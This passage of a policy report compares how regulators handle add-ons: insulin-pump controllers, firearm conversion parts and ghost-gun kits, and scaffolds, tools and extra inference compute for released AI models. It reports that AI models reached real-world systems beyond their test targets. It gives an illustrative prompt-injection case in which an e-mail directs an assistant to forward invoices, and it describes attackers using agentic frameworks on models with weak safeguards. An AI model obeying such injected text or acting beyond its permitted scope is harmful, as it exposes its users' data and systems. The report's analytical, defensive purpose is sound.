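Both companies that left have since used the controller category for their own software. The FDA cleared the algorithm in Insulet's Omnipod 5 in December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and a Medtronic program in February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). So the category has become a normal route to market, but patients still have only a limited version of the free choice of components they hoped for.

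FDA clearance does not remove every risk of connecting devices. When the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that lost communication or a security flaw could lead to a wrong dose, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. In February 2025, the FDA alerted patients to reports that smartphones had failed to sound alarms from diabetes devices, and advised them to check their settings after changes to a phone's hardware or software (FDA, 2025). A phone company that makes no medical devices can change an interface that patients depend on.

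### Why the approach suited insulin systems

The FDA had to define only three types of component, each with a narrow job, whereas interface duties for AI tools would have to cover a far more varied set. A few companies also made nearly all the monitors and pumps and needed the FDA's permission to sell them, so the agency could give each company duties and expect it to carry them out. Drone parts come from many more suppliers, most of whom don't need such permission.

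Results were also easy to measure because the monitor that guides the dose records whether it worked. This is why a trial with 97 people could find a clear benefit in 24 weeks. Rare accidents are harder to measure, and the controller rules let the FDA require makers to keep collecting data after a product goes on sale.

The agency could be patient with home builders because the danger fell mainly on people who had chosen to accept it. It warned them and left them to decide, which would have been indefensible if their systems had threatened bystanders. However, 236 of the 558 participants (42%) in the study by Lum and colleagues were under 14, and their parents had presumably made the choice for them.

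Perhaps most important, the users and the regulator wanted nearly the same thing. Patients who switch to an approved system get a product that a doctor can prescribe and a company has to support, and they don't have to compile code. Some still prefer to build their own system because it costs less or can be adjusted more freely.

People may find it harder in future to join approved devices into home-built systems. Secure pairing protects a pump from intruders, but it can also block a program that the owner has written. O'Donnell and Quigley report that manufacturers, citing cybersecurity and privacy, are restricting access to the data that home-built systems depend on. The loss would be greatest where there is no approved substitute. A case report from China, *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, notes that none of the main commercial systems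 was approved or sold there when it was written, so patients who wanted automatic dosing had to rely on home-built ones.

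## Regulating the part that converts a firearm

The FDA wrote its rules for connected insulin devices after patients had already connected them. Congress acted much earlier on one kind of firearm add-on. Since 1968, parts made to turn an ordinary gun into a machine gun have legally counted as a machine gun themselves, even if their owner has no gun to put them in. The law therefore avoided the gap in the imaginary town's bicycle rule. But it has been difficult to decide which devices the definition covers, and a growing number of people break the law.

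### A part that counts as a weapon

A semiautomatic gun fires one shot per trigger pull, while a machine gun can keep firing as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically shoots more than once "by a single function of the trigger". Congress extended the definition in 1968 to combinations of parts for converting a weapon into a machine gun, and in 1986 to single parts. Under the current text, published on govinfo, a single part counts only if it is "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for conversion, while a combination of parts need only be designed and intended for that purpose.

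The law's definition covers the conversion part itself, so prosecutors can charge someone for possessing one without finding a converted gun. It also covers a dealer who sells parts but never touches a gun. Semiautomatic guns, the base technology, stay legal for the many people who never convert them. The 2018 ban on armed drones, by contrast, applies only when someone flies an armed drone.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, decides which parts meet the test. In 1981, ATF ruled that a conversion device, sold under several trade names for use in a common type of rifle, was a machine gun by itself. It applied the ruling only to devices made from November 1981 onwards, so people who had bought one earlier did not become offenders. In 1986, Congress banned civilians from possessing machine guns other than those they already lawfully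 owned, which left ATF much less room for such leniency.

### Bump stocks

A bump stock is an accessory that helps a shooter fire a semiautomatic rifle almost as fast as some machine guns. According to the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), ATF concluded more than ten times, under several administrations, that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machinegun. It did so again in April 2017. That October a gunman using rifles with bump stocks fired into the crowd at a music festival in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500.

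Within days, members of Congress proposed bills to ban bump stocks and other devices designed to make semiautomatic rifles fire faster. None passed. ATF instead issued a rule in 2018 that reinterpreted the existing definition of a machinegun to include bump stocks. Owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender them, or face prosecution. The Regulatory Review's *After Cargill, ATF's Legal Woes Are Likely to Continue* (2024) points out that owners received no compensation, although the agency had spent years saying the devices were legal. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no authority to impose one and that only legislation would work.

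Michael Cargill, a gun dealer in Texas, surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean what the trigger itself does. With or without a bump stock, the trigger has to reset between shots, so each shot requires a separate function. Thomas added that the firing was not automatic either, because the shooter had to keep exerting effort beyond holding the trigger.

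Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, focused on the shooter's action. In her reading, one pull of the trigger starts the firing and the rifle continues, which is what Congress meant by a machinegun. She thought the majority had made the machinegun ban easy to evade, and wrote that it "puts bump stocks back in civilian hands", as quoted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Supreme Court rejects Trump-era ban on gun bump stocks* (2024). The majority replied that the law was far from useless because it still covered ordinary machine guns.

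The two readings give the same answer for most guns but different answers for a bump stock, so there a court has to choose between them. Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by Townhall, that Congress could have tied the definition to a weapon's rate of fire but had chosen the trigger. A limit on the rate of fire would have covered bump stocks more easily, but it would have been harder to apply because how fast a semiautomatic rifle fires depends partly on the shooter.

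The clause on conversion parts covers only parts that turn a weapon into a machinegun, so its scope depends on how "machinegun" is defined. Once the Court decided that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet that definition, the clause did not cover the bump stock either and could not close the gap.

Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the majority, wrote that the remedy was simple: "Congress can amend the law." By then, such bills had been stalling for almost seven years. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, estimated that bump stocks might immediately become legal in up to 34 states that had no ban of their own. ATF had acted about 14 months after the Las Vegas shooting, but people had been using bump stocks for years before it, so the regulatory lag was longer.

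### Kits and unfinished parts

A second statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, governs the ordinary gun trade. Dealers need a federal licence and must check buyers' backgrounds and keep records. Manufacturers must put a serial number on each gun. The act's definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and names starter guns as an example. It also includes the frame or receiver, the main body of a gun, even when sold separately.

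In 1968 few individuals could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes how 3D printing and stronger plastics changed this, and how companies began selling kits of parts for customers to finish. Some sellers maintained that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold them without background checks or serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the Court that its efforts to find their owners had been almost entirely futile.

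ATF responded in 2022, at least five years after the guns began turning up in crimes, with a rule that applied the act to kits, and to unfinished frames and receivers, that someone could readily complete. The agency would judge what counted as "readily" by factors such as the time, skill and equipment needed and whether the buyer could get any missing parts. The rule did not cover raw material, such as an unmachined casting.

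Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the act could not cover any kit or unfinished part, however close to completion. Because the claim was so broad, the government could defeat it by showing that the rule lawfully covered some products. Justice Neil Gorsuch identified one, a kit that contained every component of a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools, which was no harder than converting a starter gun. The Court upheld the rule in March 2025 by seven votes to two, without deciding which less complete kits might fall outside it. Thomas, now in dissent, wrote that the kits "do not meet the statutory definition", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court upholds Biden-era ATF rule for 'ghost guns'*.

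The challengers also argued that a broad reading of "receiver" could affect the older machine-gun law, which uses the same term and covers a machinegun's receiver as well as the whole weapon. If "receiver" includes anything that someone could readily turn into one, they said, the receiver of an ordinary AR-15, a very popular semiautomatic rifle, might count as a machinegun, and its owner would be committing a serious crime. The government assured the Court that AR-15 receivers did not qualify, and Gorsuch wrote that nothing in the decision suggested otherwise.

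The rule suffered another legal setback in August 2026, this time on constitutional grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions* reports that Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. He objected that ATF alone would decide when "a hunk of metal or plastic" became a regulated item, according to Columbia Gorge News. The government won on the administrative law claims, the ground on which the Supreme Court had ruled for it. O'Connor's injunction protects the company Defense Distributed and all current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The rule still binds everyone else, but the exception is large because anyone can join the foundation.

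### Designed for converting, or readily converted

Congress and ATF based the legality of a conversion part on its purpose, but decided whether a kit counts as a firearm by how much work remains to complete it.

A test of purpose can be fairly predictable if courts infer the purpose from the object. In *United States v. Thomas Kuzma* (2020), a federal appeals court interpreted a related phrase, for weapons "designed to shoot" automatically. Judge Collins wrote that the phrase referred to a specific configuration of objective structural features, and the court rejected the defendant's argument that the definition was too vague. Under that approach, a seller cannot make a conversion part legal by printing a disclaimer on the box. But a single part with a genuine second use is not "solely and exclusively" for conversion, and an accessory that achieves a similar result in another way may fall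 outside the test altogether, as the bump stock did.

A test based on how much work remains is harder to get around, because a company gains little by leaving the last few minutes of assembly to the customer. But people who want to obey the law cannot tell where the line is, since one buyer might finish a kit in 20 minutes and another might need a weekend. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF's Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) complains that the rule covers objects that could work as guns only after more manufacturing. That is true, but the same description fits a kit that a buyer can finish in 20 minutes.

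ATF could have reduced the uncertainty by setting a numerical threshold, such as regulating every kit that an average buyer could finish within an hour. Owners and manufacturers would then have known roughly which kits were regulated, but manufacturers could have avoided the rule by selling kits that took 70 minutes. Nvidia similarly slowed the links on its chips to stay below an American export limit. The European Union has nonetheless tried a numerical test to decide when a company that modifies an AI model becomes responsible for the modified model.

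An agency can also rule on individual products in advance, but this protects owners only if the agency stands by those rulings. Bump stock owners had more than ten favourable rulings and still had to give up their bump stocks. If Congress wants to broaden a definition, it can exempt what people already own, as the 1981 ruling did. The older items then stay in circulation, which is a smaller problem for a rare part than for one that thousands of people have bought.

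### What the police recover

Conversion parts have become much more common even though the law plainly covers them. beSpacific's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* gives ATF's figures of 814 devices recovered from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021. The Justice Department later reported that recoveries rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023.

Some of this increase may come from better records, since police find more devices when they look for them. ATF added a separate tracing category for conversion devices only in 2023, according to CBS News. But the new category cannot explain the rise before 2021, and the seizures have continued. In July 2026, Steffen's *Alleged Cincinnati firearms trafficker charged with selling Glock switches to gang members* (2026) reported at least nine federal cases over three months in southern Ohio alone. CBS News' *Nearly 1,000 machine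 gun "switch" kits seized in Hennepin County, sheriff says* (2026) reported that a single operation in the Minneapolis area that November seized kits worth nearly $400,000. The operation seized more kits than the number of devices ATF recovered nationwide between 2012 and 2016.

The supply has changed more than the law. When ATF issued its 1981 ruling, the products had trade names, so it could find the companies behind them. Now buyers can order cheap devices from abroad, which customs officers easily miss because they are small. Other people print them at home. ATF's trafficking assessment describes a case that involved several conversion devices, 3D-printed gun parts and a working printed pistol. Someone who makes a part for personal use has no supplier for the police to investigate and no customers who might report the sale.

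The conversion clause still lets police seize a part and prosecutors charge its owner before anyone fires a converted gun. No one knows how many people it deters. The low numbers before 2017 could mean that the ban worked well while the parts were hard to get, or that few criminals wanted them.

The law around the clause has also begun to loosen. Silencers are another add-on that Congress regulated separately from the gun, and until recently buyers had to register them and pay a $200 tax. Congress abolished the tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles, and in August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that the registration requirement could not stand without it. On 9 October the Justice Department stopped enforcing registration for these items nationwide (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). The judge's reasoning does not easily extend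 to conversion parts, because a May 2026 Federal Register notice confirms that the zero tax rate does not apply to machine guns, and a separate criminal ban also covers them.

Gun owners are now challenging that ban too. In *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), before the Fifth Circuit, the plaintiffs want to modify their firearms in ways the ban prohibits. They argue that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not cover what they do within one state. On 4 November the court voted nine to eight against hearing the case immediately as a full court. The ban remains in force while a smaller panel hears the appeal. In dissent, Judge Andrew Oldham thought it odd that the court had agreed to reconsider Congress's power over guns in the case of a convicted heroin dealer, but not in one brought by hobbyists who had asked for permission first.

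## How much tools and surrounding software add to a released AI model

Unlike a gun conversion part, which has one known effect, an add-on to an AI model may double the model's score on one kind of task and do nothing for another. Researchers can measure the effect more directly than in most of the historical cases, because they can run the same model with and without the add-on. Their results range from no detectable gain to almost 30 percentage points, and the reasons for that spread matter more than the average.

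### Five kinds of enhancement

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques for improving a model after its initial training, called post-training enhancements. The term is broader than post-deployment enhancements because it includes work a developer does before release. The paper sorts the techniques into five kinds, which differ in whether they require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

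In the first kind, tool use, the model learns to call outside programs. WebGPT trained the language model GPT-3 on recordings of people answering questions with a web browser, which changed the model's weights. Training for each tool is often unnecessary now, because once a model has learned to call tools in general, anyone can give it a new one by describing the tool in text.

Prompting means changing the text that goes into the model. A user might include a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. Scaffolding puts a program around the model. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out one after another. Neither prompting nor scaffolding requires access to the model's weights.

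A fourth approach is to generate several answers and choose one. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the program submits the answer the model gives most often. This also leaves the model's weights unchanged. A more complex method uses a verifier, a second model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, but it doesn't require changing the model that writes the solutions.

The last kind, better training data, always changes the weights. In one project, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the model further on those that worked. Outsiders can train a model this way if its weights are public, but with a closed model they depend on whatever training service the developer sells.

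| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Cost of each use | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged | Needed here, often not today |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times | Not needed |
| Scaffolding | Agent that tests and revises its code (LATS) | Over 10 | None | 80 times | Not needed |
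| Choosing an answer | Verifier rates 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | Only to train the verifier |
| Training data | Self-written coding puzzles | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged | Needed |

### Translating gains into training computation

Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit for comparing improvements across tests, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may not equal ten on a general knowledge test. They chose the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the improvement. In principle, researchers train a model with an amount of computation *C*, add the enhancement, and record the new score. They then work out the amount *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

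compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

If a model with a browser performs as well as a plain model trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. For instance, a model with 6 billion weights and a verifier solved more mathematical word problems than a model with 175 billion weights. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the verifier improved performance at least as much as roughly that increase in training computation would have.

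Where no such pair existed, they estimated from a trend. One improved way of training a verifier raised a score by 8 percentage points, while a model with 200 times the training computation scored 20 points higher. If each multiplication of computation by the same factor adds the same number of points, the 8 points are worth

200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

times the training computation. Most of the gains they calculated were above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original, although one project that retrained a model on scientific papers spent about 10%. The cost of using the model varied much more, from no change to a hundredfold increase or more.

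These figures come from models that are now several years old. A gain of 20 means that a model matches one trained with 20 times the computation on a particular test, not overall. Toolformer, a small model trained to use five tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and arithmetic questions but showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Training a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions raised human ratings of how well it followed them by as much as increasing its training computation more than 3,900 times would have, but it produced no gain on many standard language tests.

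A very large gain can also mean that more training barely helps with the task. The trend method gave a factor of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a hard mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues took as a sign that the method had broken down. Researchers who publish a new technique also have an incentive to report the tests on which it performs best. The measure is meaningless for some of the most important add-ons. A language model without tools cannot operate laboratory equipment however long its developer trains it, so no *C*′ exists.

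The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. Three enhancements worth a factor of 5 each would give a factor of 125 if they were independent, but two of them may correct the same mistakes. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques one at a time to a model that solved 6.7% of problems. The rate went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered it slightly, but together they nearly doubled it. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns in general but had too few studies of combinations to estimate them.

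### The developer's training and the outsider's add-ons

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an experiment that separated the developer's contribution to the agents' performance from an outsider's. METR gave a series of agents 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web service or repairing a server. Each agent was a model in a scaffold, which is software that lets the model repeatedly choose an action, such as running a command, and see the result.

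METR first held the scaffold fixed and changed the model. The agent completed 5% of the tasks with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 30% with the June 2023 version. That improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then kept the June 2023 model but rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse with the same model than METR's simplest one, so added software can also make a model less capable.

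METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. Its staff had spent only a day or two on the raw model, which may exaggerate OpenAI's share of the improvement. They could also train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, so someone who stole the weights might have improved it more. The tasks were general, and developers have less reason to train a model for dangerous work, so outsiders may be able to improve it more in those areas.

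### The same model in different scaffolds

The gain from a scaffold varies across later experiments. The largest differences appear on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 entries submitted between 2023 and 2025. When a model appeared in at least two scaffolds, its best and worst results typically differed by 15.6 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and fixed between 168 and 317 of the faults, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries all fell within 8.8 points of one another.

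Those entries came from different teams with different budgets, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference in results. One team submitted the same model three times under the same scaffold name and fixed 198, 277 and then 314 faults. The team presumably improved the scaffold between submissions, and the model's developer had no part in those changes. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed, so the model's own ability can't be found by subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold.

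*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) removed some of this uncertainty by testing five models in each of three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse, read files and combine what it finds. One scaffold, called ReAct, was a simple loop of thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before starting. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

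A software fault had interrupted many of the Claude runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. When Starace excluded the affected runs, the gap for Opus doubled to 28 points and the gap for Sonnet rose to 22. The simple loop also had a different web tool, so these figures combine the effects of the scaffold and the tool. This is a serious flaw for judging scaffold design, but it matters less here because the scaffold and the tool are both add-ons to the same model.

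METR (2026) found almost no gain from using two commercial products tuned for programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, instead of its own general scaffolds. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%, so Codex was if anything slightly worse. Part of the reason may be that people normally supervise these products. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered further help, although there was no user to reply.

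Yet *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that the same Opus 4.5 performed 20.5% better with Anthropic's own agent software than in a general scaffold. That comparison covered only ten scenarios, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Both results could also be right, because the gain from a scaffold depends on what it is compared with. METR had spent years refining the scaffolds it compared with Claude Code. Many leaderboard entries use crude loops, and a team that starts with one has far more to gain from a better scaffold.

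A change of scaffold can also alter which tasks a model solves without raising its total score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). On a scale where 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models identically, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) attributes some of the variation to differences in how models work in each scaffold. On the test of reproducing scientific results, Opus 4.5 read results from images 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. A model may therefore fail a dangerous task in a safety test that uses one scaffold but complete it in another, even if its average score is the same in both.

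### Whether better models need less help

If scaffolds mainly compensate for weaknesses, their value should shrink as models improve. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers some evidence of this. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold. A new model in a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. By late 2025 the gap between the best scaffolds and minimal ones was narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had lost their value, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

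Starace predicted, before collecting any data, that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds. This was roughly true on the easier questions, where the gaps were 4 to 13 points for the three flagship models and 23 for Haiku. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Sonnet did. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, think that in some cases asking which scaffold someone is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

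These findings are consistent with each other if developers gradually train models to do what scaffolds used to do. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and current reasoning models work step by step without being prompted to. A scaffold that only adds this kind of planning becomes redundant for the tasks it was built for. But a stronger model can also use help that a weaker one can't. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use their tools at all. If so, the gain from any particular scaffold tends to shrink over time, but the gain from the best available scaffold on the hardest tasks may not.

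### Paying for more computation at the time of use

The simplest enhancement is to let a finished model work for longer. This takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a model. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Raising the token limit changes neither the model's weights nor the amount of training computation, on which several AI laws base their thresholds.

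Until recently, raising the limit on tokens per task did little to improve performance. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and the models needed more than 10 million to solve about 8% of the tasks.

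The success rate grew by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase in tokens, to 1.25 billion. Costs therefore rise quickly, but from a low base. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

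Irregular suggests judging such attempts by the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, one success costs $200. The cost per success first falls as the token limit increases, because more attempts succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can easily tell which attempts worked cares more about this cost than the success rate.

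AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the tests to other subjects. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software engineering tests by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on a mixed academic test by about 22%. Extra tokens made no difference on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

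Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI estimates each model's time horizon on computer security tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. AISI reports elsewhere that without the 2.5-million-token limit, its newest models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate a time horizon.

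A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, since an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites a test called MirrorCode, by the research group Epoch AI, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On work that would have taken an engineer weeks, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

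METR, by contrast, found that the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed when the token budget rose from 8 million to 32 million. METR's tasks and scaffold differed from AISI's, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that a larger budget does not always improve the result. Evaluators can find out whether a larger budget helps only by raising the limit until the score stops rising, and few have the resources to do that for every model and task.

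### What changes when a model can act

Connecting a model to tools changes what happens when it fails or when someone misuses it, even if its test scores, which measure how often it succeeds, stay the same. If a model without tools gives bad advice about a bank transfer, the user may notice, but a model with access to the account can send the money itself. AISI has found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities, including asset transfers.

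Davidson and colleagues describe an early example from chemistry, in which researchers connected GPT-4 to web search, laboratory equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. After a short request for a substance such as ibuprofen, the system looked up a procedure, wrote the code for the robot and interpreted the results. GPT-4 alone could have produced a recipe, but a person would have had to carry it out, and the need for that person's skill and judgement would have been an obstacle to misuse.

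Connected models can also do things that nobody intended. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. These tests give a model tools for breaking into a practice system, and the same tools work on any other system the model can reach.

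The text that a connected model reads is another source of danger. A language model receives its instructions and its material as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, e-mail or document that a model might read, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an AI office assistant can read a manager's mail and send replies. A stranger e-mails the manager and includes a sentence telling any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the stranger gets the invoices without breaking into the mail account.

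Macros in documents posed a similar problem, but Microsoft could eventually block them because a macro is a distinct part of a file that software can detect and refuse to run. An injected instruction is ordinary language inside a message that the assistant must read to be useful. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which makes the attack less likely to work but still possible.

Each new source a model can read, or action it can take, adds ways for a stranger's text to trigger an action. An assistant that reads e-mail, web pages and shared files, and can send messages, make payments and delete files, has nine such routes, because text from any of the three sources could trigger any of the three actions. Adding a fourth source and a fourth kind of action would make sixteen. Each connection may be safe on its own, since a model that reads the web but cannot act can only be misled,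 and a model that makes payments but reads nothing from strangers is hard for an attacker to manipulate. Organisations can reduce the danger by separating the two abilities or by requiring a person to approve every payment. But people who see many harmless requests tend to approve them out of habit, as Office users did with macro warnings.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence of how scaffolds help attackers outside the laboratory emerged in autumn 2026. In September, Martin reported that cyberattacks had not risen to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attackers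 using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are scaffolds that security professionals designed for red teaming, in which a company pays experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

The attackers combined the frameworks with cheap models whose weights are public, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The models did not have to be new or especially good. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, said many used older models with safeguards that were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without suggesting how. The agent found and exploited a weakness in about 90 minutes.

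*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. The officials still described "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In 1983 the 414s also needed only default passwords, but they had to try each computer themselves.

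Add-ons of this kind greatly increase the number of organisations that one attacker can target in a day, though they may do very little to help that attacker complete harder tasks. Most tests of AI models report success on difficult tasks, so they are badly suited to detecting this increase in scale.

The NCSC gave no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The frameworks also send so many requests that defenders can easily spot them, and attackers who use AI more quietly may be missing from the reports. The agency said that ordinary good practice, such as installing security fixes promptly, would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but many organisations did not follow such practice even before these tools existed.

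In early December the agency published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. The agency's November assessment covered past attacks, many of which used cheap or outdated models. An attacker who obtains a stronger model can put it into the same framework and may then be able to exploit weaknesses that the older models could not.

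## What AI rules count when a model is extended after release

The main laws on advanced AI models apply when a developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train one. A scaffold, a new tool or a higher token limit adds nothing to that number, even if it makes the model far better at a task. Further training adds to it, but usually very little. Companies can therefore improve a released model a great deal without triggering new duties, although a few rules address additions directly.

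### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the European market, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, about a thousand A100s would take a year to reach the threshold.

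California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The states took this threshold from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Rule | Line (operations) | What counts towards it | Main duties |
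|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup>, as a rough guide | Training | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | Training before release and the provider's own later training | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| EU, someone else's model modified | One third of the original training | The modification alone | Documentation of the modification |
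| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Original training and the developer's later training | Report on each new model, incident reports, safety framework from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training | Incident reports, safety framework from large developers |

Only the one-third rule, from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is aimed at outsiders who change a finished model. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model, the company legally responsible for it on the European market, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training computation as a sign of such a change. If the original model was in the systemic-risk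 class, the modifier must also notify the Commission.

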